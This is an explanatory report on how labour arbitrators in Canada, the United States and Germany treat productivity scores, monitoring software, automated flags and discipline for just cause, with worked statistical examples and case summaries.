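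This protection for unions may not last. Littler notes that four federal appeals courts use contract coverage. One of them, the D.C. Circuit, is considering the Endurance appeal, and Law360's *Endurance Environmental Solutions, LLC v. NLRB* listed no ruling as of April 2026. The board also has a new majority, and Taft expects it to bring contract coverage back (*A New NLRB Majority*). That majority overturned a precedent for the first time in September 2026, one on workers' outbursts during protests (Law360, *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*). A return to contract coverage would help InfraSource only if its agreements contain wording that can cover cameras. In the D.C. Circuit appeal, the Teamsters argue that Endurance loses under either standard.

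Proving that an employer failed to bargain over cameras may also do little for a worker they caught. The brewer Anheuser-Busch installed hidden cameras without bargaining and disciplined employees for misconduct on the footage. The NLRB decided in 2007 that those employees were not entitled to reinstatement or back pay. Canadian arbitrators, by contrast, tend to exclude footage that an employer obtained by breaking the collective agreement.

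The duty to bargain is separate from the ban on spying on union activity. In 2024 the D.C. Circuit reviewed an NLRB finding that Stern Produce, a food distributor, had unlawfully surveilled a known union supporter when a supervisor texted him to uncover his truck's camera. The court called the NLRB's reasoning "nonsense", according to Stanevich, Ring and Beck in *D.C. Circuit Rejects NLRB Surveillance Decision as “Nonsense”*. The judges did not consider whether an employer must bargain before it installs cameras.

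### When the threshold changes every week

Suppose a unionized grocery warehouse in Ontario uses software to set its minimum picking rate. Every Monday the program sets the minimum, in cases per hour, at 85% of the previous week's median rate. A worker below the minimum for the week gets a warning, and three warnings in two months lead to a suspension. The company has explained all of this in writing.

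| Week | Previous week's median | Minimum | One worker's rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 102.0 | 108 | Pass |
| 2 | 130 | 110.5 | 108 | Warning |
| 3 | 132 | 112.2 | 110 | Warning |
| 4 | 124 | 105.4 | 108 | Pass |
| 5 | 136 | 115.6 | 114 | Warning and suspension |

The worker passed in week 1 and received her second warning in week 3 for working faster. In week 5 she worked faster than in any week she passed, and was suspended.

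The company can argue that the rule never changed. The method was the same for everyone and can be stated in one sentence, and workers are subject to moving standards elsewhere, such as sales rankings. A highway with electronic speed signs has a clear limit even though the number changes with traffic.

A minimum that changes each week is comparable to a variable speed limit on a highway only if the company posts the number before the shift. Drivers can obey a variable limit because they see the sign before they reach that stretch of road. If the warehouse displays "112.2" on Monday morning, a worker knows the minimum she has to meet that week. If it publishes only the formula, she cannot work out the minimum without last week's median, which is in the company's database.

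The comparison fails completely if the program uses the current week's median. Nobody, including the managers, can then know the minimum until the week is over, because it depends on how fast everyone works that week. A worker who picks 112 cases an hour on Tuesday cannot tell whether she is breaking the rule. The method is public, but all she can learn from it is that she has to keep up with her colleagues.

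Laskin's view of company rules as an advance indication of discipline suggests testing whether a worker could tell, from what she knew when her shift began, if the work she planned to do would put her in breach. Notice of the method is enough only if it lets her tell. The posted weekly number meets this test, but the formula alone does not, nor does a minimum calculated at the end of the week, however well the company explains it. A changing target is easier to accept for a bonus, because a worker who misses it loses an extra payment but keeps a clean record.

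An arbitrator could find every posted minimum clear and still reject the suspension. The warnings add up as if they were repeated breaches of one rule, although the worker faced a different minimum each time. Progressive discipline assumes that a worker who keeps breaking a rule is failing to correct herself, but this worker had improved.

The case is harder when the formula is replaced by a statistical model that the vendor retrains each week on dozens of signals, because neither the warehouse nor the vendor can then state a minimum. The employer's best argument is that supervisors' standards have always been vague. Arbitrators uphold discipline for careless work without requiring a definition of care. But a supervisor who calls a worker careless can point to the crushed boxes and show the worker how to stack them, while the worker can't learn from the model's score what to correct. The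 employer could sensibly use the score only to decide whose work a supervisor should look at, and base any discipline on what the supervisor finds.

### How a union gets the vendor's records

In a hearing about the warehouse, the union would need each week's minimum, the data behind it and the record of any changes. The union first asks the employer for these records. If the employer refuses, the arbitrator can order it to produce them before or during the hearing.

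Many arbitrators decide disclosure requests using the approach from Paula Knopf's 1993 award in *West Park Hospital*. The documents must be arguably relevant, and the request must be specific and clearly connected to the issues in dispute. The request must not be a fishing expedition, and disclosure must not cause undue prejudice. A request for "everything about the algorithm" would probably fail. A better request would cover the records of the worker's shifts, the settings in force on those dates, the log of changes to those settings, and the number of alerts that managers cancelled in the same period.

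Even if the vendor holds the records, an arbitrator can order the employer to produce those it has the power to obtain, and a customer can usually export its own data from the vendor's system. The employer may know surprisingly little beyond that, as Rehn did about Samsara. For records that only the vendor has, the arbitrator can summon a witness from the vendor and require them to bring documents. That works poorly when the vendor is abroad, since an Ontario summons has no direct force in California, where Samsara is based.

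American unions have a broader right to information. An employer must give the union information relevant to a grievance, even without a hearing, and refusing is itself an unfair labour practice. In a 2024 charge, the Operating Engineers accused InfraSource of refusing to provide information (NLRB, 2024). A collective agreement can narrow this right. In a 2024 case described by Stanevich and colleagues, the D.C. Circuit told the NLRB to use ordinary contract interpretation to decide whether a union had given up its claim to some records.

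Vendors and employers object most often that the records contain trade secrets. This objection has some force for source code, which a competitor could copy, but very little for a threshold that leads to discipline. The KVP conditions require an employer to tell workers its rule, so it cannot treat the threshold as a secret once it has punished someone for missing it. Unions seldom need the code anyway. If the dispute is about whether an eleven-minute gap was a break or a jammed scanner, the scan log and the maintenance record will probably settle it.

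Another objection is that workers who know how a system works will evade it. This is a serious concern for fraud-detection software, since a thief who knows the program ignores refunds under $20 will keep them under $20. The objection makes no sense for a production target, because the employer wants workers to meet it.

An arbitrator can limit who sees information that is genuinely secret. Usually only the union's lawyer and an expert may see it, and they must promise to use it only for the arbitration and return it afterwards. The United States Supreme Court approved a similar compromise in *Detroit Edison v. NLRB* (1979). A union had asked for the aptitude test that an electricity company used to reject union members for a better job, and the company feared that the questions would leak. The court held that the NLRB should not have ordered the company to give the test directly to the union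 when the company had offered to give it to a psychologist of the union's choice.

An expert under such an order can check the system, but the worker may still not learn why it flagged her. If the employer will not disclose enough even under the order, or the vendor will not cooperate, the arbitrator can decline to rely on the score. A federal judge in Texas took that approach in 2017, when Houston's teachers challenged job decisions based on a private vendor's secret scoring formula, which kept them from checking their own scores. The judge reasoned that the remedy for such a policy was to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". He was applying the constitutional right to due process, which binds only public employers, but an arbitrator can reach the same result without it, because an employer that has to prove its case bears the consequences of withholding evidence.

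## Productivity scores and the standards behind them

A union that has the records behind a productivity score can check whether the score measures work fairly. Many scores compare a worker's time with an engineered standard, an expected time or output that the employer calculates for a task from measurements.

### How timed tasks become a score

An engineer who sets a standard for picking cases in a warehouse divides the job into small steps, such as walking to the shelf, lifting a case, scanning it and placing it on a pallet. The engineer times each step over many repetitions, or adds up published times for basic movements. Because the worker under observation may be unusually quick or slow, the engineer then adjusts the result for pace, and finally adds an allowance for personal breaks, fatigue and ordinary delays:

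Standard time = observed time × pace rating × (1 + allowance)

Suppose a worker takes 0.40 minutes per case, the engineer rates her pace at 110% of normal, and the employer adds a 15% allowance. The standard is 0.40 × 1.10 × 1.15 = 0.506 minutes per case, or about 119 cases an hour. If the engineer had rated her pace as normal, the standard would be 0.46 minutes, or about 130 cases an hour. The measured time is the same, so the difference comes entirely from the engineer's opinion of her pace.

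Software turns the standard into a running score. It multiplies the number of tasks a worker has finished by the standard time per task, then divides the result by the time she spent on them. If the standard allows about 405 minutes for picking 800 cases and she takes 430, her score is 94%. But if she spent 20 of those minutes waiting for a jammed conveyor and logged them as downtime, the program divides by 410 instead and gives her 99%. If the pass mark is 95%, she passes only if she logged the jam.

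An arbitrator is unlikely to redo the engineer's calculation, but can still test the standard in several ways:

| What the arbitrator can test | What can go wrong | Records that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| How the employer set the standard | The engineer timed only a few quick workers, or the warehouse layout has changed since | The time study, its date and the pace ratings |
| What the standard leaves out | Heavy cases, crowded aisles, breakdowns, quality of work | The list of timed steps, the allowances and the downtime log |
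| Whether the employer applies it evenly | Managers excuse some workers, or give them easier work | Scores, assignments and discipline for the whole crew |
| Whether the employer collected the data lawfully | The employer gave no notice, or gathered the data for another purpose | Privacy notices and the monitoring policy |

Most of these objections fit tests that arbitrators already use. A badly measured standard may be unreasonable under KVP, and uneven treatment breaches the KVP requirement that rules be enforced consistently. Whether the data is lawful usually depends on a privacy statute or on what the employer promised, so a union can win on that ground without proving that the pace is too fast.

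### Downtime at a liquor warehouse

The British Columbia Liquor Distribution Branch, a government body that supplies the province's liquor stores, had a productivity monitoring policy at its Delta warehouse and disciplined several workers for time lost between picks, after the start of the shift, and before and after breaks. Their union, BCGEU, filed a grievance against the policy. According to the union, an arbitrator ruled by August 2023 that the employer had breached both KVP (misdated to 1975 in the union's notice) and the province's Freedom of Information and Protection of Privacy Act.

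The Act applies to the warehouse because a public body runs it. A public body may collect personal information only if it relates directly to one of the body's activities and is necessary for that activity. The body must also generally tell people why it is collecting the information. An arbitrator applied the necessity requirement in a case described in HR Insider's *Arbitrator Awards Damages For Employer’s Privacy-Breaching Access Of YouTube Video*. Private employers in the province have similar duties under a separate statute. According to Mondaq's *If you want to collect and use employee personal information*, the pulp producer Zellstoff Celgar breached those duties by not telling employees that it could use swipe-card data for discipline.

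The union argued that all discipline under the liquor warehouse policy rested on unlawfully obtained evidence until the employer proved that it had fixed the breaches. It planned to demand that the employer withdraw the discipline and compensate the workers. The argument is strong if the scan records are the only proof of the downtime, but weaker if a supervisor also saw a worker standing idle, because that testimony doesn't depend on the software.

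The arbitrator told the employer to work out a remedy in consultation with the union, and did not rewrite the policy. The employer went ahead with its own version. When the union objected at a meeting on 25 August, the employer agreed to work with it. Meanwhile, the union advised its members to follow the policy and "take no more than three minutes per pick."

The union won the grievance, but the workers still had to keep to the same limit. An employer can often cure a privacy breach by giving proper notice and narrowing what it collects, then go back to measuring workers. A privacy ruling also need not settle whether a flat three-minute limit is reasonable. If the limit applies to every pick, it does not allow for how far the worker had to walk or whether a pallet was blocking the aisle. To challenge that, a union would need evidence of how long ordinary picks take and which ones run over.

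### Repair times at the US Postal Service

A standard can also become unusable for discipline because of how the employer describes it. In *United States Postal Service and American Postal Workers Union*, Arbitrator Shyam Das (2009) ruled on a 1998 maintenance bulletin for the Postal Service's fleet of about 220,000 vehicles. The bulletin set estimated repair times for two levels of inspection. For an office car, it set 1.5 hours for the basic inspection and 2 hours for the more thorough one.

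The American Postal Workers Union (APWU) objected that the time allowances left out some of the work. The Postal Service allowed half an hour more for the thorough inspection than for the other one, all of it for a brake check, although the thorough inspection also included the emission controls. The allowance was the same whether or not the mechanic had to change the coolant, which the union's witness said took 15 to 20 minutes. The Postal Service answered that a machine did most of the coolant work and that another added check took about ten seconds.

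Das did not have to decide who was right. The national agreement required the Postal Service to give the union 60 days' notice of changes to rules that directly related to wages, hours or working conditions, and required such changes to be fair, reasonable and equitable. The Postal Service said it owed no notice because the times were only a tool for scheduling repairs.

The employer's witnesses differed on when workers could be disciplined. Wayne Corey, who managed vehicle operations, testified that discipline was an option for a "habitual offender". John Dockins, from the department that handled the contract, said that slow repairs might lead a manager to investigate, but that discipline would need another ground, such as excessive breaks. The union's evidence of threatened warnings in Mississippi and California was second-hand, and Das found no proof that anyone had actually been disciplined.

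He accepted the Postal Service's official position and formally denied the union's appeal, but held that the Postal Service "cannot have it both ways". It could not discipline a mechanic for exceeding the times, however often, or use the times to judge anyone's pace. It also could not routinely require mechanics to explain overruns, although it could expect a comment when a job took significantly longer than usual.

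The award is dated 27 May 2009, almost eleven years after the APWU appealed. The union reported it that June in *Repairs Times Not a Basis for Discipline* (2009). *Vehicle Maintenance Estimated Repair Times Cannot Be Used for Discipline*, a summary on the union's website dated January 2026, calls the award "recent".

Under Das's reasoning, an employer that calls its times a standard has to defend them as one, and an employer that calls them estimates cannot use them against workers. A Canadian union could ask an employer at the start of a hearing whether its target is a standard or an estimate. If the employer says that the target only helps to plan shifts, the union can hold it to that answer, and if it says that the target is a standard, KVP applies. This protection depends on the employer's answer, however, because Das relied on the Postal Service's position and did not find that the times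 were inaccurate. A union could not use the same argument against an employer that openly announces a disciplinary standard.

### Projected workloads for letter carriers

Letter carriers have a long-running dispute with the Postal Service over software that projects how much time they need. The software, called the Delivery Operations Information System, starts from a rate of 18 letters or 8 flats (large envelopes and magazines) a minute for sorting mail before a route. According to Letter Carrier Connection, a supervisor enters the day's mail volume, and the program projects each carrier's time from the speed recorded at the carrier's last inspection. When the carrier leaves for the street, the program computes the time taken as a percentage of the standard time. A carrier at 112% took 12% longer than the standard.

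The union's main complaint is that managers enter the mail volumes. Suppose a carrier sorts 900 letters and 400 flats in 100 minutes, which is exactly the standard rate. If the supervisor enters 800 letters and 350 flats, the program calculates an expected time of about 88 minutes and reports the carrier as 13% too slow. The formula and the carrier's time are both correct, so only a recount of the mail would show the mistake.

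The National Association of Letter Carriers (NALC) settled two national disputes over these projections. In a 2007 settlement, the Postal Service agreed that projections do not by themselves determine a carrier's workload and "cannot be used as the sole basis for corrective action", according to NALC's *Contract Talk*. The settlement also makes management responsible for recording volumes accurately, according to NALC Branch 41. A 2011 settlement arose from a dispute over an "office efficiency tool" from Indiana but covers any projection tool the Postal Service uses or later develops, according to NALC.

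The wording about future tools matters because the Postal Service kept replacing the software, and a commitment about one program might not cover the next. Letter Carrier Connection's *DOIS Delivery Operations Information System* lists six programs or predecessors since 1979, and six documents from 1979 to 2001 in which the union finds commitments against discipline. Under the 2011 wording, the union could apply the old limit to the Performance Engagement Tool, a newer program for supervisors, as it does in NALC's *Workplace issues*. The union still has to enforce the limit, and NALC Branch 41 has a standard grievance form about these projections, with blanks for the carrier's name and the date.

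The word "sole" weakens the settlements, because a supervisor who adds one observation, such as a carrier talking to a colleague for two minutes, can say that the projection was not the only basis for a warning. Das's ruling on mechanics does not have this gap because it bars any reliance on a failure to meet a repair time. For letter carriers, an arbitrator would have to ask whether the other evidence could support the discipline without the projection.

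### The German ruling on permanent scoring

In the American and Canadian disputes, unions mostly objected to employers using scores for discipline. In *1 ABR 46/15* (2017), Germany's Federal Labour Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht) struck down a scoring system that prescribed no penalties. An insurer with 38 claims offices wanted to record its claims handlers' work in what it called workload statistics, but could not agree on terms with its works council, the elected body that represents employees within a German company. A conciliation committee, which settles such disputes much as an interest arbitrator does, imposed the system in June 2012, and two lower courts upheld it.

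The software counted nearly everything a claims handler did and compared each result with the average for the handler's group:

| Measure | Difference from the group average that triggered a report |
|---|---|
| Written items processed | 20% |
| Calls answered | 20% |
| Open claims | 10% |
| Overdue items | 10% |
| Average follow-up time after a call | 15% |
| Forced log-offs after an unanswered call | 100% |

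The committee had included many safeguards. The group leader's report on a handler stayed blank unless at least one main measure, such as calls answered, differed too much from the average in either direction. If there was a difference over 26 weeks, the leader had to meet with the handler so they could look for the cause together. If a difference persisted across six consecutive four-week reports, the software emailed the head of the office without naming the handler. Managers lost access to the shorter reports after 12 weeks, and under the terms, a difference did not in itself count against anyone.

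The court accepted that an employer may want to find out how work is distributed and make it more efficient. It doubted that these statistics would help, because they counted tasks without regard to their difficulty or the quality of the result. At the hearing, neither side could explain how the figures would reveal the causes of a difference. But the court assumed in the insurer's favour that the statistics were necessary, and decided the case on the last step of the proportionality test.

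It found the intrusion serious because the recording was detailed, continuous and covered most of the job. Handlers would feel constant pressure to look unremarkable on every measure to avoid a meeting or something worse. Limits on access did not solve this, since new reports arrived every week indefinitely. The insurer could have run temporary surveys at offices whose productivity was out of line, rather than record everyone everywhere.

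The handlers also could not tell during the week how they compared with the group average, because the software calculated it only at the end. A handler whose work stayed the same could cross the limit because a slow colleague left the group. The reports could also mislead managers. Someone who answered 21% fewer calls than average but did well on everything else would appear in a report, while someone 9% below average on every measure would not.

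The judges relied on the constitutional right of personality and a statute that requires employers and works councils to protect it, so the ruling has no direct force in Canada. Its reasoning is still useful to a union that wants to challenge a score before anyone loses pay because of it. KVP fits such a case poorly because it mainly covers rules backed by discipline, but the balancing of interests can apply to monitoring alone. An employer would answer that counting claims is much milder than filming people, and many arbitrators would probably agree. The union would do better to emphasize how much of the working day the system covers than how private any single number is.

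The ruling did not forbid measuring output, though the court suggested measuring less of it. That protects privacy, but scores from short periods vary more.

### Failing a standard by chance

Even an accurate score varies from month to month. In a hypothetical warehouse with a pass mark of 95, a worker whose true average is 97 meets the standard. Her monthly scores have a standard deviation of 4, so about two-thirds of them fall between 93 and 101. She works equally hard every month, and the differences come from the mix of orders, delays and luck.

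The pass mark is 2 points, or half a standard deviation, below her average. If the scores follow a normal distribution, she falls below 95 in about 31% of months and passes in 69%. If the months are also independent, her chance of passing nine in a row is 0.69^9, or about 4%, so she has about a 96% chance of failing at least once. Suppose the employer gives an oral warning for the first failure, a written warning for the second, a suspension for the third and dismissal for the fourth, and no earlier discipline expires in the meantime.

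| Step on the discipline ladder | Chance of reaching it within 9 months | Within 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Oral warning | 96% | 99% |
| Written warning | 82% | 92% |
| Suspension | 56% | 77% |
| Dismissal | 29% | 53% |

She is more likely than not to lose her job within a year, although she meets the standard on average and has not changed how she works. The employer's records would show four failures after three chances to improve. They might also make the warnings look effective, since she has a 69% chance of passing in the month after each one, whatever her supervisor says. To have a 90% chance of nine clean months, she has to average about 104, so the ladder effectively requires much more than the announced 95.

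The employer can fairly answer that a pass mark of 95 already includes a margin, because the standard is 100. This margin protects a worker who averages 100, since she would fail about 11% of months and have only a 1% chance of four failures in nine months. The risk falls mostly on workers who average slightly above 95, but they also meet the pass mark.

The employer could greatly reduce the problem by averaging scores over a longer period. Averaged over the nine months, the worker at 97 would have about a 7% chance of falling below 95, while a worker whose true average was 92 would have a 99% chance. Nine months is a long time to wait for proof of slow work, so a three-month average would be a reasonable compromise, with a 19% chance of wrongly failing the first worker and a 90% chance of identifying the second as slow.

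The figure of 4 is an assumption, and a real dispute would depend on the actual spread. The union can measure it by asking for the monthly scores of the whole crew, including people who have never been disciplined. Monthly scores may also not be independent. A worker who spends the winter in a crowded aisle may fail several months in a row, which makes a long run of failures more likely than the table suggests. Such a run would suggest that the standard leaves out something that affects scores, such as crowding.

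The worker in the example would fail seven or more of nine months by chance only about once in 200 times. According to Canadian HR Reporter, a Martin Brower warehouse worker met a 95% standard in two of nine months, and luck is an unlikely reason for a record like that. Two or three narrow failures in nine months, however, would give an arbitrator little evidence that a worker is below standard.

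### Written standards and favouritism

Workers can also benefit from scoring, because the alternative is usually a supervisor's opinion. A supervisor who thinks a worker is lazy may be wrong or may dislike her, and without scores the worker has little evidence to rebut the claim. If she has scored above 100 for a year, she can show the arbitrator her record. A written standard also lets a union compare how the employer treated two people with the same score.

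Employers also defend time standards as a matter of fairness to employees. That argument appears in a 2004 training manual for postal mechanics, on the ground that too often "twenty percent of the work force is doing eighty percent" of the work. The union put the manual in evidence before Das, but quoted it only to show that the repair times were standards. Das noted that it was unclear where some of the manual's strong opinions came from. Still, the complaint is familiar, and employees who cover for a slow colleague have reason to want better evidence than rumour.

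Some workers are asking for clearer standards. The union Unifor opened talks on a first collective agreement at Amazon's warehouse in Delta, British Columbia, in October 2025. Unifor's *Speed-ups and workload dominate discussions at Amazon bargaining table* (2025) reports that a survey and conversations with workers found speed-ups and "rampant favouritism" to be among the most important problems. The union also offers workers a template letter, *Request for Written Clarification of Productivity Standards*, which asks management to state the expected rate, how it tracks inactive time, and the level at which coaching or discipline may begin.

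Productivity scores do not remove favouritism if a supervisor decides who gets the easy work. Suppose one picker gets full pallets near the loading dock and another gets single heavy cases scattered across the building. If the standard does not fully adjust for distance and weight, the first will score higher every week without the supervisor changing anything in the software. A union that wants scoring to reduce favouritism therefore needs the assignment records as well as the scores. It could also bargain for workers to rotate through the zones or choose them by seniority, so that the supervisor no longer controls who gets the easier work.

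## Automated flags, proof and discipline for just cause

An automated flag is a system's report that a worker has probably broken a rule or missed a target. An employer that disciplines a worker over a flag must prove the misconduct on the balance of probabilities, meaning that it more likely happened than not. In *F.H. v. McDougall* (2008), the Supreme Court of Canada held that this standard applies to every civil allegation, however serious, but that the evidence must always be clear, convincing and cogent.

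### How often a flag is right

Suppose a delivery company's cab cameras check drivers for phone use 20,000 times a day. A driver is holding a phone in 0.5% of the checks. The software detects 90% of these violations and raises a false alarm in 1% of the checks where the driver is not holding one.

The 20,000 checks include 100 real violations, and the software flags 90 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 19,900 checks, which makes 199 false alarms. Managers therefore receive 289 flags, of which 90, or 31%, are correct. A flag alone does not prove a violation, because the flagged driver is probably innocent.

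The vendor could still truthfully call the software 99% accurate, since it classified 19,791 of the 20,000 checks correctly. Most flags are wrong because innocent moments outnumber violations by 199 to 1. The same software would do much better at a company where drivers often use their phones:

| Checks with a real violation | Real flags a day | False alarms a day | Share of flags that are real |
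|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 18 | 200 | 8% |
| 0.5% | 90 | 199 | 31% |
| 1.1% | 198 | 198 | 50% |
| 5% | 900 | 190 | 83% |

An employer that wants to rely on flags alone would therefore need evidence of the vendor's error rates and of how common the violation is at its own site, because a flag is weaker evidence when fewer drivers commit the violation.

Even a flag that is probably right is a poor basis for discipline. In the last row of the table, a company that sent a warning for every flag would send 190 undeserved warnings a day. The arbitrator has to decide what one driver did at one moment, but the 83% figure covers the whole day's flags. Evidence about the incident, such as the clip or the driver's phone records, usually exists, and an employer that does not produce it gives the arbitrator a reason to doubt the rest of its evidence.

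Drug tests raise the same difficulty. Human Resources Director's *Arbitrator kills cannabis suspension* (2026) describes a Canadian award in which a positive urine test was not enough proof to support the penalty. Urine can test positive for cannabis long after the effects have worn off. A positive test and an automated flag are both signs of misconduct, and the employer still has to connect them to something the worker did.

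Repeated flags from one camera often share a cause, so an employer that acts only on repeated flags may still have weak proof. A driver who rests her cheek on her hand, for example, may set off the same false alarm every day. If a second, unrelated system with the same error rates flagged the same moment, the chance that the driver was holding a phone would rise from 31% to 98%.

### When a person checks the flag

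A company can improve these odds by having someone watch each clip before it disciplines anyone. Suppose a careful reviewer confirms 95% of the real violations and 5% of the false alarms. She passes on about 86 real violations and 10 false alarms, so 90% of the flags she confirms are correct. A hurried reviewer who confirms 98% of the real violations and 90% of the false alarms passes on about 88 real violations and 179 false alarms. Only 33% of the flags he confirms are correct, hardly better than with no review.

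Both companies can say that a person verified every flag, but the careful reviewer rejects two-thirds of them and the hurried one about 8%. A union should ask for the rejection rate. A low rate may also mean that the software makes few mistakes, and having someone else watch a sample of the confirmed clips would show whether it does.

Some automated flags come with no footage for a reviewer to watch. A manager who checks a warehouse's scan log, for example, can confirm only that there was a gap between scans, and has to ask the worker and her colleagues what caused it.

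Privacy limits can also make proof harder. A two-second clip might show a driver raising her hand to her ear but leave out the scratch that followed. An employer that keeps short clips should therefore ask the driver about a flag within days, while she may still remember what happened.

### When the employer should not have the data

An employer may be unable to rely on accurate data if it collected the data improperly. Zellstoff Celgar, a British Columbia pulp producer, installed a swipe-card system that recorded when each employee entered and left its mill. According to Mondaq, the company told employees that the system was for safety, so that it would know who was on site in an evacuation. It later acknowledged that it had also planned to use the records eventually for attendance and payroll. It dismissed three employees for time theft, based partly on the records.

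Mondaq's *The Need To Notify Evidence Ruled Inadmissible Due To Privacy Violation* describes a lead-hand welder who reported his own hours. The company compared his reports with swipe data. In 2017 arbitrator Blasina excluded the data because the company had not given employees the notice that the province's privacy statute requires.

Mondaq reports that the company then tried again, offering more swipe data along with the admissions the welder had made when managers questioned him about the discrepancies. Blasina again excluded the data but allowed the admissions. He held that a breach of statute may be a good reason to refuse evidence, but that British Columbia arbitrators have discretion and are not required to exclude it automatically. Arbitrator Sims, who heard the other two grievances, also excluded the data. He said most arbitrators balance the interests involved and take a position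 between excluding everything and admitting everything.

The ruling on admissions gives the employer back much of what it lost, because a manager can use improper data to decide whom to question and what to ask, then rely on the answers. The ruling can be defended on the grounds that a worker's own account of what he did is better evidence than a door log, and excluding it could protect a proven thief. But a worker who cannot remember may simply agree with the record. If a manager says that the system shows her leaving at 3:10 on the 14th and she replies, "I suppose so," her answer adds nothing to the data. An arbitrator could reasonably give weight to an admission only if it contains something the records did not.

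Some arbitrators are stricter about excluding evidence. Wilson (2026), in *Random drug testing at TTC violates Charter*, reports a ruling that Toronto's transit commission could not rely on evidence it had obtained in violation of an employee's reasonable expectation of privacy. In the Autoliv case, Crljenica drew from earlier awards the principle that evidence obtained by breaking the collective agreement is also excluded.

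The union at Zellstoff Celgar also filed a policy grievance for damages. The company argued that an arbitrator could not award them unless the province's privacy commissioner had already made an order. According to Mondaq, arbitrator Pekeles disagreed, holding that he could enforce the privacy statute as though it were part of the collective agreement, and he ordered a hearing on the harm. By then the company had given the union notice of how it might use the swipe data.

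### Wm. Scott in Canada

If the employer proves the misconduct, the arbitrator still has to decide whether there was just cause for the penalty. Canadian arbitrators have not always had that power. In the 1960s a shipbuilding company in Port Arthur, Ontario, dismissed three employees who had left their jobs to work for someone else, and an arbitrator reduced the penalty to a suspension. Bora Laskin, then a judge of the Ontario Court of Appeal, upheld the arbitrator's decision, writing that "there are no fixed consequences for specified types of misconduct". The Supreme Court of Canada reversed Laskin's decision in 1968, holding that once an employer had proper cause for discipline, an arbitrator could not review its choice of penalty. Legislatures across the country then changed the law to restore the arbitrators' power.

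British Columbia's version came before its labour board in a case about an employee dismissed for statements about inefficiency at her plant. The British Columbia Labour Relations Board's *William Scott & Co. v. C.F.A.W., Local P-162* (1976), known as *Wm. Scott*, set out three questions that arbitrators still use:

1. Did the worker give the employer cause for any discipline?
2. If so, was dismissal excessive in all the circumstances?
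3. If it was excessive, what penalty would be just instead?

Arbitrators examine the second question most closely. The British Columbia Labour Relations Board listed five considerations: how serious the offence was, whether it was planned or repeated or a momentary lapse, the worker's length of service and record, whether the employer had tried milder discipline, and whether it had treated this worker more harshly than its usual policies provided. The Board added that no offence, even one as serious as theft, automatically justifies dismissal. Using a program to dismiss everyone who reaches a set number of points conflicts with that principle.

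### Daugherty's seven questions in the United States

American arbitrators have no single test for just cause. The best-known list of questions comes from the labour economist Carroll Daugherty, who attached it to a 1966 award about a wire company. Daugherty (1966) wrote in *Test Applicable For Learning Whether Employer Had Just And Proper Cause* that a "no" to any of the questions normally means that the employer lacked just cause. The table gives each question in brief, with an estimate of how far software could meet it.

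| Question | Could software meet it? |
|---|---|
| Did the employer warn the worker what could happen? | Yes: a program can send everyone the rule and the penalty and log who opened the message |
| Was the rule reasonably related to running the business and to the performance the employer could expect? | No: that depends on why the employer made the rule |
| Did the employer try to find out, before disciplining her, whether she broke the rule? | Partly: it can gather records, but excuses often lie outside them |
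| Was the investigation fair and objective? | Partly: it has no grudges, but it may repeat its own mistakes |
| Did the investigation produce substantial evidence? | Only if enough of its flags are right, or a clip shows the act |
| Did the employer apply its rules and penalties evenly? | Largely, if it detects everyone's violations equally well |
| Did the penalty fit the offence and the worker's record? | Only for the facts that someone has built into it |

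Arbitrators use the list less than its fame suggests. The law professor John Dunsford, a past president of the National Academy of Arbitrators, attacked it in *Arbitral Discretion* (1989). He objected to the three questions about the employer's investigation because he thought they misstated what arbitrators generally require. He did not object to the questions about notice, reasonable rules or even treatment.

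Dunsford traced those questions to Daugherty's work on a railroad board. The referee there heard no witnesses and only reviewed management's findings, so the quality of the employer's investigation mattered a great deal. An ordinary arbitrator hears the evidence afresh and can correct a poor investigation. Dunsford also feared that a fixed list would distract arbitrators from what the two sides disagreed about.

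His example was a 1964 award about a man who fitted metal tops to fibre drums. A foreman saw him kick a drum and damage two tops, and fired him on the spot. Daugherty accepted that the man's bad record would otherwise have supported dismissal, but reinstated him, without back pay, because nobody had investigated first. Dunsford pointed out that this amounted to a four-month suspension, again without an investigation.

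Unions had their own reasons to doubt the seven questions. In *Time to Update the Union Handbook on ‘Just Cause’*, published by Labor Notes in 2013, the union lawyer Robert Schwartz pointed to a 2008 study by the academy in which only 8.5% of arbitrators used the list, many of them only when both sides cited the questions. Schwartz thought the list left out progressive discipline, in which the employer starts with a mild penalty, and mitigating circumstances such as poor training.

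He also found no published award that reinstated a dismissed worker simply because the investigation was insufficient. The drum case comes close, though the foreman there had not investigated at all. An American union should not expect to win merely because an employer let software do its investigating. It has a better chance if it can show that the lack of inquiry left the employer with weak evidence.

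Some arbitrators still consider much of the list. According to Bloomberg Government's *Case* (2026), Lee Hornberger upheld MV Transportation's dismissal of a worker over an alleged threat to a colleague in a March 2026 decision, citing a reasonable investigation, a known rule, fair application and testimony from three other co-workers.

### What software can and cannot do

In Daugherty's notes on a fair investigation, a manager may act as both prosecutor and judge, but not as a witness. A system that detects a violation and then issues the penalty is in effect both witness and judge. A separate judge is useful partly because a second person may catch the first one's mistake. If one system does both jobs, an error in detecting the violation carries through to the penalty uncorrected. This problem remains even if, as the vendor could argue, the ban exists because a manager who saw the incident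 wants people to believe him, a motive software lacks.

The requirement to hear the worker's side survives the criticism of the list, since Schwartz's replacement also requires an interview or a hearing before discipline. Software can do part of this well. A chatbot could question a driver in her own language within an hour of a flag and check her answer against the repair log, which is more than many supervisors do. The more important question is whether her answer can change the result. Daugherty would not let an employer make up later for failing to hear the worker before discipline, because he thought positions had usually hardened by the time a grievance reached a hearing.

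Unions sometimes agree that workers cannot challenge certain responses to automated flags. The City of New York's *Telematics Geotab Alert and Disciplinary Matrix* links alerts from tracking devices in city vehicles to penalties. The parties agree that a counselling memo is not discipline and that an employee cannot challenge it, though she may answer in writing within ten days. A driver who receives a memo over a false alarm therefore cannot have it withdrawn.

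Software's consistency helps an employer show even treatment, but uneven detection can undo this. If only the newer trucks have cameras, two drivers who use their phones equally often will have very different records. A camera that misreads drivers in dark glasses will put them at a disadvantage, even though every flag carries the same penalty. An arbitrator checking for even treatment should therefore compare how workers were flagged as well as what happened to them afterwards.

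Fitting the penalty to the person is the hardest part of discipline to automate. Laskin wrote that employers and unions were wise to leave room for considering "the worker as an individual". A program could do some of this by adding a penalty step for each breach, subtracting one for ten years' service and halving the count after a clean year. That would be better than applying the same ladder of penalties to everyone, and more predictable than many managers' decisions.

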